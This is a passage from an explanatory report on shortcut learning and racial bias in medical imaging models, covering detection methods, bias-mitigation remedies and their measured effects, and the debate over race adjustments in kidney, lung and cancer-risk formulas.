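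Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 drops in performance after erasure. Experiments with known answers give this conclusion some support. When Sharma made the healthy comparison group younger, the drop nearly doubled in unmatched patients but stayed about the same in matched ones. When Sharma altered the features of ill patients to make them look older, the matched test detected the change.

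However, the test detected only a small part of the overlap. With the largest alteration to the retinal features, performance fell by 0.125 in unmatched patients but by only 0.007 in matched patients, because the classifier could rebuild much of the lost signal from other features. The test also produced false alarms of up to 0.005. A moderate overlap could therefore go unnoticed, and the method would then attribute the whole drop in performance to a shortcut.

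"Shortcut" has a broader meaning in this study than in Brown and colleagues' test. If glaucoma is more common among a clinic's older patients, using age can improve the predictions. Calling age a shortcut is more convincing for PAPILA, whose healthy participants were younger than its patients because of how the dataset was put together. The study did not test race, and its matching did not account for hospital or scanner.

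Sharma suggests that auditors who can see only a model's scores check whether the disease score rises with age among healthy people. In PAPILA, the correlation between age and score in this group was 0.26 for one model. After fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular dataset, it was 0.47 to 0.50, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.83. If the disease were more common in old age, a calibrated model would also give older healthy people somewhat higher scores, so the correlation shows that the scores depend on age but not that this dependence is wrong. The increase is still a good reason to repeat an audit after fine-tuning.

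### What heat maps can and cannot show

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. It can expose an obvious fault, as when Zech and colleagues used heat maps to find the metal tokens. But they also found that, in a typical NIH X-ray, 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. They describe heat maps as an "inexact" way to identify what drives a prediction.

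The main limitation of a heat map is that it shows a location but not the feature the network found there. *Mask of Truth* warns that a glaucoma network could focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature. A doctor would hope to see a bright optic disc on the map, but it would look the same if the network were using the disc to estimate the patient's age. People who inspect maps one at a time can also miss a faint pattern spread across thousands of images.

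*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces inspection with a statistical comparison called OSCAR. It uses three networks: the diagnostic network under test, one that learns the same diagnosis from data balanced by, say, sex, and one that learns to predict sex. The researchers divide each heat map into regions, rank the regions by importance and take each region's median rank across all the test images. They then calculate how closely the tested network's ranking resembles the sex network's, after accounting for what both share with the balanced network. A high value of this partial correlation suggests that the tested network gives weight to the regions that contain information about sex.

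For networks that detect effusion in chest X-rays, this correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 when the training data strongly linked effusion to sex. It fell towards zero as the researchers weakened the link. The AUROC of a probe for sex changed much less. In one network, it was 0.92 for the most biased version and 0.91 for the balanced one.

In the most biased training data, 99.5% of the women had an effusion and 99.5% of the men did not. The correlation had largely disappeared by the time both figures had fallen to 60%, even though effusion rates still differed by 20 percentage points between women and men. In MIMIC-CXR, effusion rates differ by only 11 percentage points between White and Black patients, so OSCAR might not detect a shortcut based on that difference. Finding the suspect regions also did little to correct the chest X-ray networks. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of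 those regions, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another.

OSCAR needs heat maps that reflect what the network uses, and images that line up well enough to compare regions. Other detectors have their own weaknesses, and some report shortcuts in data that has none. *SHORTKIT-ML* therefore combines several detectors and checks whether they agree.

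### When the label is wrong

Agreement between detection methods is no help if they all rely on the same faulty label. G-AUDIT measures how well an attribute predicts the label. External validation compares a model's predictions with another hospital's labels, and shortcut testing and erasure both count errors against labels. Optum's model was well calibrated against cost for both Black and White patients. A test at another hospital would probably have given the same result, because the manufacturer's national data contained the same disparity in illness.

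A biased label can make an audit favor the worse model. In the hypothetical hospital, an auditor who trusted the records would report that the correct model overestimates the risk in group B by a factor of two.

Finding this kind of error requires a measure of health that does not depend on the decisions suspected of causing it. The diagnoses and laboratory results that revealed the disparity in Optum's model only partly meet this requirement. UK Biobank's blood tests meet it better because every participant had them.

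A hospital can obtain similar evidence by testing a random sample of patients its doctors did not test. In the hypothetical hospital, 500 people in group B had no test and were recorded as healthy. Suppose the hospital tests 50 of them. If the records are right, none will be ill. If 20% of the 500 are ill, the hospital should find about ten cases, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 70,000. This requires no access to the model, but the hospital has to examine people whom its doctors saw no reason to examine.

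## Can a shortcut be trained out of a model?

Developers who find a shortcut can rebalance the training data, change the training objective, alter the images or correct the trained model's scores. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on chest X-rays, often with a shortcut they added themselves so they would know what the model should ignore. If the label itself is wrong, the usual remedy is to replace it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they used chronic conditions instead of spending.

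### Rebalancing the data

If an illness is recorded more often in one group, developers can give the other group's cases more weight, or add copies of them to the training data, until the rates match. The patient's group then no longer predicts the label, so detecting the group doesn't improve the model's predictions.

In the hypothetical hospital where doctors tested everyone in group A but only half of group B, the records showed 200 cases per 1,000 people in A and 100 in B. Counting each of B's cases 2.25 times turns 100 cases and 900 healthy people into 225 and 900, which is a rate of 20%, the same as in A. The model would then predict the correct risk for both groups. But if doctors had tested everyone and only 10% of B were ill, the labels would be the same, and the same weighting would make the model predict twice B's true risk. Developers who rebalance data this way assume that the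 disease is equally common in both groups, and they can't check this from the labels.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients, so a small group has little influence on the result. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied an alternative called GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). Its objective is

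min over *θ* of [max over *g* of *L*(*g*, *θ*)],

where *θ* stands for the model's internal numbers and *L*(*g*, *θ*) is the average loss among patients in group *g*. Suppose the loss is 0.30 for 900 patients in one group and 0.60 for 100 in another. A change that brings these to 0.35 and 0.50 raises the overall average from 0.33 to 0.365, so ordinary training would reject it. GroupDRO would accept it, because the highest group loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

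A large network can memorise its training data until the loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves GroupDRO nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO needs strong regularisation, meaning constraints that stop the network from fitting the training data too closely. Also, if a group has the highest loss because its disease is harder to see, training may make the model worse for everyone else without helping that group much. Yang and colleagues warn of this "leveling down" for methods that enforce equal error rates in general.

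### Hiding the patient's group from the diagnosis

Adversarial training works like Brown and colleagues' shortcut test with a negative *λ*. A second classifier learns to predict race from the network's internal features, while training changes those features to make the classifier less accurate. If the method succeeds, no classifier can predict race from the features better than chance.

Feature separation, also called disentanglement, divides the features into a part **z**₁ for the disease and a part **z**₂ for the attribute that might serve as a shortcut. In outline, training reduces

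disease loss + attribute loss + *λ* × *D*(**z**₁, **z**₂),

where *D* measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. One choice is the distance correlation, which is zero only if they are statistically independent. The diagnosis then uses **z**₁ alone.

Müller and Berens compared these methods on detecting effusions in CheXpert X-rays. They selected training images so that the patient's sex correctly indicated the diagnosis in 95% of them. They then tested the networks on CheXpert's ordinary test images and on a set in which the association was reversed. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the features the networks used for diagnosis, where guessing would give 50%.

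| Method | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, association reversed | Sex predicted from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing produced most of the improvement, although it left a good deal of information about sex in the features. Adding distance correlation removed nearly all of that information but raised the AUROC by only 0.01, well within the variation between runs. Separation by mutual information, another measure of dependence, performed equally well without rebalancing, but the network took 52 minutes to train instead of three.

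These results come from an extreme case. Across the benchmark's three datasets, the remedies tended to help less when the association in the training data was weaker. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) tested several of the remedies without planting a shortcut, using 34,809 CheXpert test images, four diagnostic tasks and eight groups defined by age, sex and whether the patient was White. The gap in the table reflects differences between groups in both missed illness and false alarms.

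| Method | Gap in error rates | AUROC | White or non-White predicted from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 15.4% | 0.838 | 62.0% |
| Rebalancing | 14.3% | 0.831 | 62.0% |
| GroupDRO | 12.4% | 0.821 | 61.5% |
| Adversarial training | 15.7% | 0.818 | 61.9% |
| New separation method | 10.9% | 0.834 | 59.4% |

In this comparison, rebalancing hardly narrowed the gap. The new method did best, removing about 30% of the gap with almost no loss in AUROC, but its developers ran the comparison, and they used only one dataset. Because the groups combine three attributes, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement concerned race.

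Adversarial training failed in this comparison, although it produced the smallest average gaps at other hospitals in the study by Yang and colleagues. The studies measured different gaps, and the method is hard to tune. If training puts too little weight on hiding race, the features retain information about it, as they did here.

### When erasing race erases disease

In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of X-rays from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients show an effusion. A perfect detector would flag those shares, so its answers would carry some information about race. If developers removed all such information, the detector would have to flag the same share of each group. It would then make at least 11 errors in total on 100 X-rays from each group, however clearly the images showed the effusions.

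Developers can avoid these forced errors by removing information about race separately for ill and healthy patients, as Sun and colleagues do when they separate the features. A perfect detector would meet their condition, but an imperfect one can still lose useful information if the signs of a disease resemble the traits of a group, as glaucoma resembles ageing in the optic disc. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) blame this loss for the limited success of methods that try to make features independent of a shortcut.

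Complete erasure is also hard. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, altered the features of two chest X-ray models with LEACE, a method designed to stop any linear classifier from recovering an attribute. A small neural network could still identify sex from one model's altered features with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before erasure. For race, the AUROC fell from 0.804 to 0.666. The erasure lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02.

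Even this partial erasure affected errors. In the other model, the difference in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The evidence that erasure narrowed the gap between Black and White patients is weaker. That gap fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points in the same model, but the estimates were so uncertain that the change may not have been real. In the first model, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

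### Equal error rates or calibrated risks

If a network's features revealed nothing about race among ill patients or among healthy ones, its false-positive and false-negative rates would be the same for both racial groups. But if the disease were more common in one group, the network's predicted risks would be wrong for at least one of the two. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that this conflict between equal error rates and accurate risks is general.

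The argument is short. Let *a* be the average score of ill patients and *b* the average score of healthy ones, and suppose that both are the same in every group. If a share *π* of a group is ill, its average score is *πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*. Calibration requires this average to equal *π*, which gives

*b* / (1 − *a*) = *π* / (1 − *π*).

The left side is the same for every group, so the right side must be too, which requires equal disease rates. The only exception is a perfect model, which scores every ill patient 1 and every healthy patient 0.

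In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with 300 ill in A and 100 ill in B. A sign on the X-ray appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with the sign | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy patients with the sign | 140 of 700 | 180 of 900 |
| Risk of illness with the sign | 63% | 31% |
| Risk of illness without it | 10% | 3% |

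A model that flags everyone with the sign has the same error rates in both groups, missing 20% of ill patients and falsely flagging 20% of healthy ones. But flagged patients have a 63% risk of being ill in A and a 31% risk in B. If the model reports those calibrated risks instead, and doctors act on anything above 40%, they will treat the patients with the sign in A and miss all 100 ill patients in B. Giving everyone with the sign the pooled risk of 50% makes the error rates equal again, but 50% is too low for A and too high for B.

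Better training can't remove this conflict, although a more accurate model makes it smaller. Developers have to decide which property matters more for the model's purpose. A hospital that wants to tell patients their risk needs calibration, while one that screens X-rays to decide who sees a radiologist first may care more that the model misses the same share of illness in each group.

### Calibrating every group to the same disease rate

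Kina and Petersen treat the shortcut itself as a calibration problem. Their example is the chest tube, or drain, which leads an ordinary network to raise a patient's score for a collapsed lung. The researchers propose adjusting the scores as if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. In terms of odds, the adjustment is

new odds = old odds × [*π*\* / (1 − *π*\*)] ÷ [*π* / (1 − *π*)],

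where *π* is the group's disease rate in the training data and *π*\* is a rate that all groups share. If *π*\* is 20% in the numerical example, the risk for patients with the sign becomes 50% in both groups. Error rates are then equal, and so is the meaning of a score, provided the difference in disease rates was an accident of how someone collected the data. If A really has three times as much disease, the new scores are wrong.

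The researchers trained a network on X-rays from CheXpert. In the training data, 75% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a drain and 75% of the others did not. They then tested the network on patients who broke this pattern, with either a collapsed lung or a drain but not both. The AUROC was 0.23, so in 77% of pairs of one patient with a collapsed lung and one without, the network ranked the wrong patient higher. Fitting separate corrections for X-rays with and without a drain raised the AUROC to 0.73. For patients who followed the pattern, the corrections lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped the network identify a collapsed lung.

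The correction changed only the scores, so the network must have already detected real signs of the disease but given them too little weight. That is encouraging for hospitals that can't retrain a model. However, the test sets contained only 100 images, and the correction went too far with two foundation models, which then did better on patients who broke the pattern than on those who followed it. The method also requires knowing each new patient's group, so a developer who applied it to race would need the patient's race every time the model ran.

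### Changing the images

Another approach is to make the shortcut harder to detect. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, randomly rotated, sheared, shrank and warped chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR before training. Networks trained to identify race from the distorted images did worse, with the AUROC for Black patients falling from 0.95 to 0.83. The average AUROC of a separate network trained to detect ten findings fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724.

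Fairness changed much less than race detection did. The racial gap in error rates fell from 0.055 to 0.052, and the 95% interval for the original gap was 0.010 to 0.100. The gap between men and women fell more, from 0.027 to 0.021, even though networks could still identify sex almost perfectly in the distorted images (0.986). Hiding the attribute therefore seems a poor explanation for the smaller gap, and chance could account for both changes.

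*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* tests a gentler change, cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks on 34,400 images from MIMIC-CXR and tested them on other patients from the same hospital and on 51,627 from CheXpert. They also tried masking, which blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them.

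| Images | Race AUROC, Boston | Race AUROC, Stanford | Diagnostic AUROC, Boston | Diagnostic AUROC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

Cropping barely reduced diagnostic accuracy, but it reduced the measured encoding of race only at Stanford. The researchers kept the Stanford images for testing, so they must have trained the race probe in Boston. The lower figure at Stanford could mean that the cues the probe had learned worked less well at another hospital, not that the features contained less information about race. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford and rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston. Large effects were unlikely because information about race is spread across the whole X-ray, including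 the lungs. The baseline was also unusually good, since the researchers had already used only frontal views and varied the images during training.

### Learning from a clean subset

Developers may be able to check a few hundred images for shortcuts even if they can't check a hundred thousand. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a "teacher" network on a clean 20% of the data and a "student" on the rest, which contained a shortcut. They trained the student to match both the labels and the teacher's predictions. They compared the two networks' predictions at several intermediate layers as well as the output, because a student can learn a shortcut in its early layers.

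As shortcuts, the researchers added artificial marks to X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung. In one test, a small square matched the diagnosis in 95% of the student's images. The researchers measured how much more often a network detected a collapsed lung when the square agreed with the diagnosis than when it contradicted it. The difference was 91 percentage points for an ordinary network, 98 for GroupDRO and 9 for the student, compared with 2 for a network trained on images without squares. The researchers ran GroupDRO with its recommended settings, so it might have done better with tuning. The student did worse when the shortcut was faint noise spread across the image, with a difference of 37 points.

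Researchers can easily produce a clean subset when they add the marks themselves, but nobody can select X-rays that contain no trace of race. At best, a developer could choose images in which race does not predict the label, and a teacher model trained on them would still learn any errors in the labels.

### Which remedies need race in the data?

A developer whose records don't include race can't use most of these methods.

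| Remedy | Race in the training data | Race of each new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing, GroupDRO | Needed | Not needed |
| Adversarial training, feature separation, erasure | Needed | Not needed |
| Correcting each group's scores after training | Needed for the data used to fit the correction | Needed |
| Learning from a clean subset | Needed only to choose the subset | Not needed |
| Distorting or cropping images | Not needed | Not needed |

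Hospitals can apply the distortions of Wang, Kuo and colleagues without retraining the model, by averaging its predictions over several distorted copies of each new X-ray. Just Train Twice, a relative of rebalancing, avoids group labels by training a second network with extra weight on the patients the first one got wrong. It did little better than GroupDRO in the test with the square, leaving a difference of 95 points. Whichever remedy developers choose, they need to know patients' race to check whether it narrowed the gap.

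### Why a repair may not travel

A network that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another, as Yang and colleagues found. They divide the gap at the new hospital into two parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate).

A training remedy reduces the performance gap between groups at the original hospital. How much the gap changes at a new hospital depends on that hospital's patients, scanners and labels, which the training data don't contain. For instance, if a new scanner blurs a sign that matters more for diagnosing women, a network with no gap between men and women will acquire one.

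The repair may also have removed only one of several shortcuts. Müller and Berens repeat a warning from the COVID-19 studies that a network can switch to another cue when developers block a known one. For example, a network might stop using portable X-rays as a sign of race and start using the scanner model instead. If the first hospital uses the same scanners for everyone, tests there will show no harm, but the gap may return at a hospital where scanners differ between clinics.

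This affects how developers should choose among several trained networks. Yang and colleagues tested choosing the network that encodes the least demographic information, but they first discarded networks whose accuracy fell too far below that of the best ordinary network. This matters because a network that has lost the signs of disease may also encode little about the patient.

This rule is for developers who have no data from the place where doctors will use the model. A hospital with its own labelled X-rays can measure missed illness, false alarms and calibration in each group before it chooses. It can also set the risk threshold for its own patients, since a threshold that balanced the errors at the developer's hospital may not do so elsewhere.

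## Should race be left out of clinical models?

Correcting a model's scores separately for each racial group requires knowing every new patient's race. Many doctors would be uneasy about that, because medicine has spent several years removing race from older, much simpler formulas. Laboratories used to enter race when they estimated how well a patient's kidneys or lungs worked, but many have stopped since 2020. The dispute over those formulas also matters for newer models, although a model that can infer race from its other inputs doesn't need anyone to enter it.

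### Race as an input and race as a pattern

In a short formula, race is an input whose effect is given by a published number that anyone can look up, dispute or delete. Larger models have no such number. Optum's spending model did not use race as an input but still passed over sicker Black patients, and *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

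Deleting the race column changes a model's predictions less when the other inputs reveal a patient's race. In the hypothetical hospital that tested only half of group B, a model with the column predicts 10% for a patient in B. Without the column, it predicts 15% if the other inputs carry no information about the group, but 10.1% if a year of insurance claims makes it 99% certain that the patient belongs to B.

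Removing race from a kidney formula with three other inputs therefore does roughly what people expect, but removing it from a model that reads X-rays or whole medical records may do little except make the effect of race harder to find.

### The case for removal

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones made the best-known case for removing race in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. According to Undark's *The Downstream Effects of Fixing a Racist Lung Test* (2024), the editors brought publication forward after the murder of George Floyd. The article listed race-adjusted tools from across medicine that could change who was diagnosed, referred or treated. One was a heart failure score that gave Black patients a lower estimated risk, so doctors who followed it could direct care away from them. Jones has since told The Markup (2025) that many of these tools began as "a well-intentioned progressive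 effort to do well by Black patients".

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) accepts that race can be essential for understanding inequality and exposure to pollution or other hazards, but objects to treating a social category as a stable biological variable without justification. If one group's results are worse because of poverty or poor care, adjusting for race makes those results look normal for the group.

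The standard example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Black Americans have higher creatinine on average. As *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains, the conjecture was that they had more muscle, and the old formula raised their eGFR by about 16%. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 and 2021 formulas are

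old eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black,

new eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

The table applies them to a 55-year-old man at two levels of creatinine.

| Creatinine | Old formula, Black | Old formula, not Black | New formula, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| 3.4 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis gains priority on the kidney waiting list only when eGFR falls below 20, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Under the old formula, a White man with a creatinine of 3.6 qualified, but a Black man with the same result did not. Both qualify under the new formula. At 3.4, the White man used to qualify but now has to wait until his kidneys get worse.

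For a Black man of this age, the old formula still gives an eGFR of about 21.8 when the new one gives 20. If his eGFR falls by one point a year, the old formula delays the start of his waiting time by nearly two years.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based eGFR from July 27, 2022, according to its policy paper. In January 2023 it also required transplant programmes to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and restore their lost waiting time. By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to epocrates' summary of a study by Khazanchi and colleagues (2026). In the study, the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

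Donated kidneys are scarce, so other candidates might have received fewer of them. HCPLive (2026), which covered the same analysis of 181,314 people, reports no significant change in transplants from deceased donors for candidates who were not Black. A small loss spread over that larger group would be hard to detect.

These results show that people had waited longer because of one coefficient, but they don't show which formula estimates kidney function more accurately. Testing that requires measuring filtration directly. If Black and White patients with the same creatinine differ in their average filtration, any formula based only on creatinine, age and sex will give estimates that are too low for one group and too high for the other.

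### Who has gained and who has lost

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more hospitals and branches of medicine are giving up tools that adjust for race. The change is incomplete, even for the kidneys. McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 formula unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still calling for it to be used nationwide in decisions about medicines. A lower eGFR can help a patient onto the transplant list, but it can also lead a pharmacist to reduce a dose or a doctor to withhold a drug.

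Removing race from lung tests has had even more mixed effects. Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out, and software compares the result with the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also used race and predicted lower values for Black patients. Suppose the old equation predicts 3.6 litres for a Black man and 4.2 for a White man, and a race-neutral one predicts 3.9 for both. A Black man who blows 3.0 litres drops from 83% of the predicted value to 77%, below the usual limit of 80%. A White man who blows 3.2 litres goes from 76% to 82% and no longer counts as impaired.

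The race-neutral lung function equation introduced in 2022 is in effect a weighted average across racial groups. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024) describes a study of national survey data in which the equation changed the classification of obstructive lung disease for 3.2 million people. About 2.6 million were newly classified as having the disease, while 565,000, mostly Asian people and those outside the standard racial categories, no longer were. The study's other projections differed sharply between Black and White Americans.

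| Projected change | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| People with non-obstructive impairment | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| People disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures include people who would never apply for the job, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates. But the direction of the changes follows from the arithmetic, and no group sees only benefits. The same test result can qualify a Black worker for a disability payment and disqualify him from a job. Bonner and colleagues (2023) found that surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from Black patients when they used race-neutral equations to interpret the tests. Some patients could miss a cure as a result, although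 others could avoid a dangerous operation.

The two lung equations, with and without race, predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths almost equally well, with differences in AUROC of about 0.01 or less, so accuracy does little to settle whether race should be left out. But AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and an employer or a surgeon uses only one. At the usual threshold, the equation without race identified more of the Black patients who went on to have problems, but also flagged more who did not.

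The data also have a fault that neither equation can fix. Developers derive expected lung function from people they consider healthy. If their screening misses mild lung disease more often in a disadvantaged group, the "healthy" label is itself biased, and an equation specific to that group will treat some disease as normal.

epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025) reports that researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital applied both equations to 24,662 people and compared the results with what happened to patients later. The race-neutral equation moved 19.2% of Black patients from normal to abnormal. Their lung function declined at a similar rate to that of Black patients whom both equations classified as abnormal, which suggests that many of them had real disease. The equation also moved 15.0% of White patients from abnormal to normal.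 But the rate of decline in White patients was similar whichever equation classified them, so it gives little reason to think that those 15.0% were healthy all along.

Another option is to measure the characteristics that race has been standing in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes studying healthy people to find individual characteristics that explain the differences between groups, then testing whether equations with those characteristics can replace the ones with race, including in new populations. The paper's data also show why the old categories are a poor basis for such equations. After accounting for age and sex, participants of "other or unknown" race had lung measurements 445 millilitres lower in UK Biobank and 695 millilitres lower in an American survey. "Unknown" is not a biological trait, and a single correction for this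 category could not have suited both populations.

### The case for keeping race

The Markup reports that many doctors and hospital systems want to keep race-adjusted tools. The most detailed argument for keeping them concerns data quality. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer prediction in 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black, recruited mainly at community health centres in the southern United States.

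Having a close relative with colorectal cancer raises a person's own risk, but a medical record includes that history only if someone asked and the patient knew. Black participants were more likely than White participants not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%) and less likely to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%). Yet a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

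Zink and colleagues trained one model without race and one with it. The race-blind model has a single weight for family history, which has to serve both groups. The other model is, in outline,

log odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*F* + *b*₂*B* + *b*₃(*F* × *B*) + other inputs,

where *F* is 1 for people who report an affected relative and *B* is 1 for Black participants. The term with both lets family history count for more in one group than in the other. In the fitted model, *F* multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.80, *B* by 1.38, and the combined term by 0.56. The table compares each kind of patient with a White patient who reports no affected relative and is otherwise the same.

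| Patient | Odds, race-blind model | Odds, model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no affected relative reported | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, affected relative | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no affected relative reported | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, affected relative | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The race-blind model treats a blank family history as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and adding race improved calibration for both. Adding race barely changed the AUROC (0.606 to 0.613), but it raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. If a clinic offered screening to that half, fewer Black patients would be offered it when the model left out race.

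Missing family histories probably don't explain the whole pattern. If 12% of Black participants had an affected relative but only 5.9% reported one, the people who reported none would be at only about 5% more risk than people who truly had none, because most of them would still have no affected relative. The effect of a reported history would fall from 1.80 to about 1.7, still far above the model's estimate of 1.02 for Black participants. Some participants may also have reported a history they didn't have, for instance by mistaking which cancer a relative had. Zink and colleagues acknowledge other kinds of misreporting and other causes, and their finding held when they coded family history differently or added income, education and insurance. Race still improved the predictions, but probably not only by making up for gaps in the record.

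The economist Charles Manski uses decision theory to argue more generally that a doctor who knows more about a patient's risk can, on average, choose better for that patient. Suppose a treatment gives an ill person 19 units of benefit and does a healthy person one unit of harm, so it is worthwhile when the risk of illness is above 5%. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, who look alike apart from race. The risk is 2% in A and 6% in B. With a model that includes race, the doctor treats only B, where 60 people gain 19 units each and 940 lose one unit each, for a net benefit of 200 units. A race-blind model estimates a 4% risk for everyone, so the doctor treats nobody. Group B loses the entire net benefit, though it may be the group the developers meant to protect.

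A widely used heart disease calculator estimates a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same measurements. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* lists disproportionate prescribing of statins to Black patients as a possible harm, and notes that the race factor has become optional. By Manski's reasoning, the extra prescriptions help patients if their risk really is higher and harm them if it isn't.

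The argument assumes that the risk estimates are correct and that the doctor can treat everyone who would benefit. The second assumption fails for donor kidneys, which are scarce, so better estimates for each patient do not settle who should get one first. The first assumption fails more often, because a model can only learn risk as it appears in its records.

### When the label is wrong

In the hypothetical hospital, the two groups were equally ill and only the testing differed. A doctor there who applied Manski's advice to the recorded risks would use race to pass over the people the hospital had already failed to test. Zink and colleagues similarly warn that their own method may not improve predictions if the label is biased.

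The two faults can occur together, and then the outcome depends on their size. Suppose Black patients' true risk of colorectal cancer is 1.38 times that of similar White patients, but the records miss a share *m* of the cancers in Black patients and none in White patients. The recorded ratio is

1.38 × (1 − *m*),

which falls to 1 when *m* is about 28%. If the records miss fewer cancers than that, including race moves the predictions in the right direction, though not far enough. If they miss more, it lowers the predicted risk of the group that is more often ill.

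Zink and colleagues identified cancer cases from state registries and death records as well as surveys, and their results held under other definitions of the outcome. Untreated cancer is usually detected eventually, but labels for milder conditions are much less reliable. In UK Biobank, most people with haemoglobin in the anaemic range had no recorded diagnosis, so a 28% shortfall in diagnoses in one group is plausible.

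Some labels are doctors' decisions. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether staff in a Boston emergency department will admit a patient. Adding race raised the predicted chance of admission for White patients and lowered it for Black and Hispanic patients. The model then identified a smaller share of the Black and Hispanic patients whom doctors admitted. This can happen even with fair labels, because a calibrated model flags fewer people in a group with a lower admission rate. But admissions data alone can't show whether Black patients needed a bed less often or had to be sicker to get one. If they had to be sicker, the model with race has learned that stricter standard for admitting them.

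Leaving race out does not fix a bad label either, at least in a model with enough other inputs to infer race. A better label reduced the disparity in Optum's model, which excluded race both before and after the change.

### Criteria for keeping race in a model

Runquist's tools for health system leaders include criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a model variable. *Representational Veracity* recommends that developers first state what role race plays in the model. It might be a proxy for biology, a marker of exposure, a signal of structural racism, a way to allocate resources, or only a label for comparing results between groups. Developers should then justify that use, track versions, and be ready to revise it. For genetic data, the paper points to the US National Academies' 2023 guidance on describing populations. Race and ancestry need separate justifications because a patient's self-reported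 race does not measure ancestry.

The old kidney formula does badly by this standard, because it used race as a proxy for muscle on the basis of a conjecture. The colorectal cancer model does better, because its developers can say which input is unreliable and for which patients. They could also revise their justification if clinics began to record family history equally well for everyone, by refitting the model and checking whether the combined term had moved from 0.56 towards 1. If it had, race would no longer be needed to account for the unreliable input, though the separate factor of 1.38 would still need an explanation.

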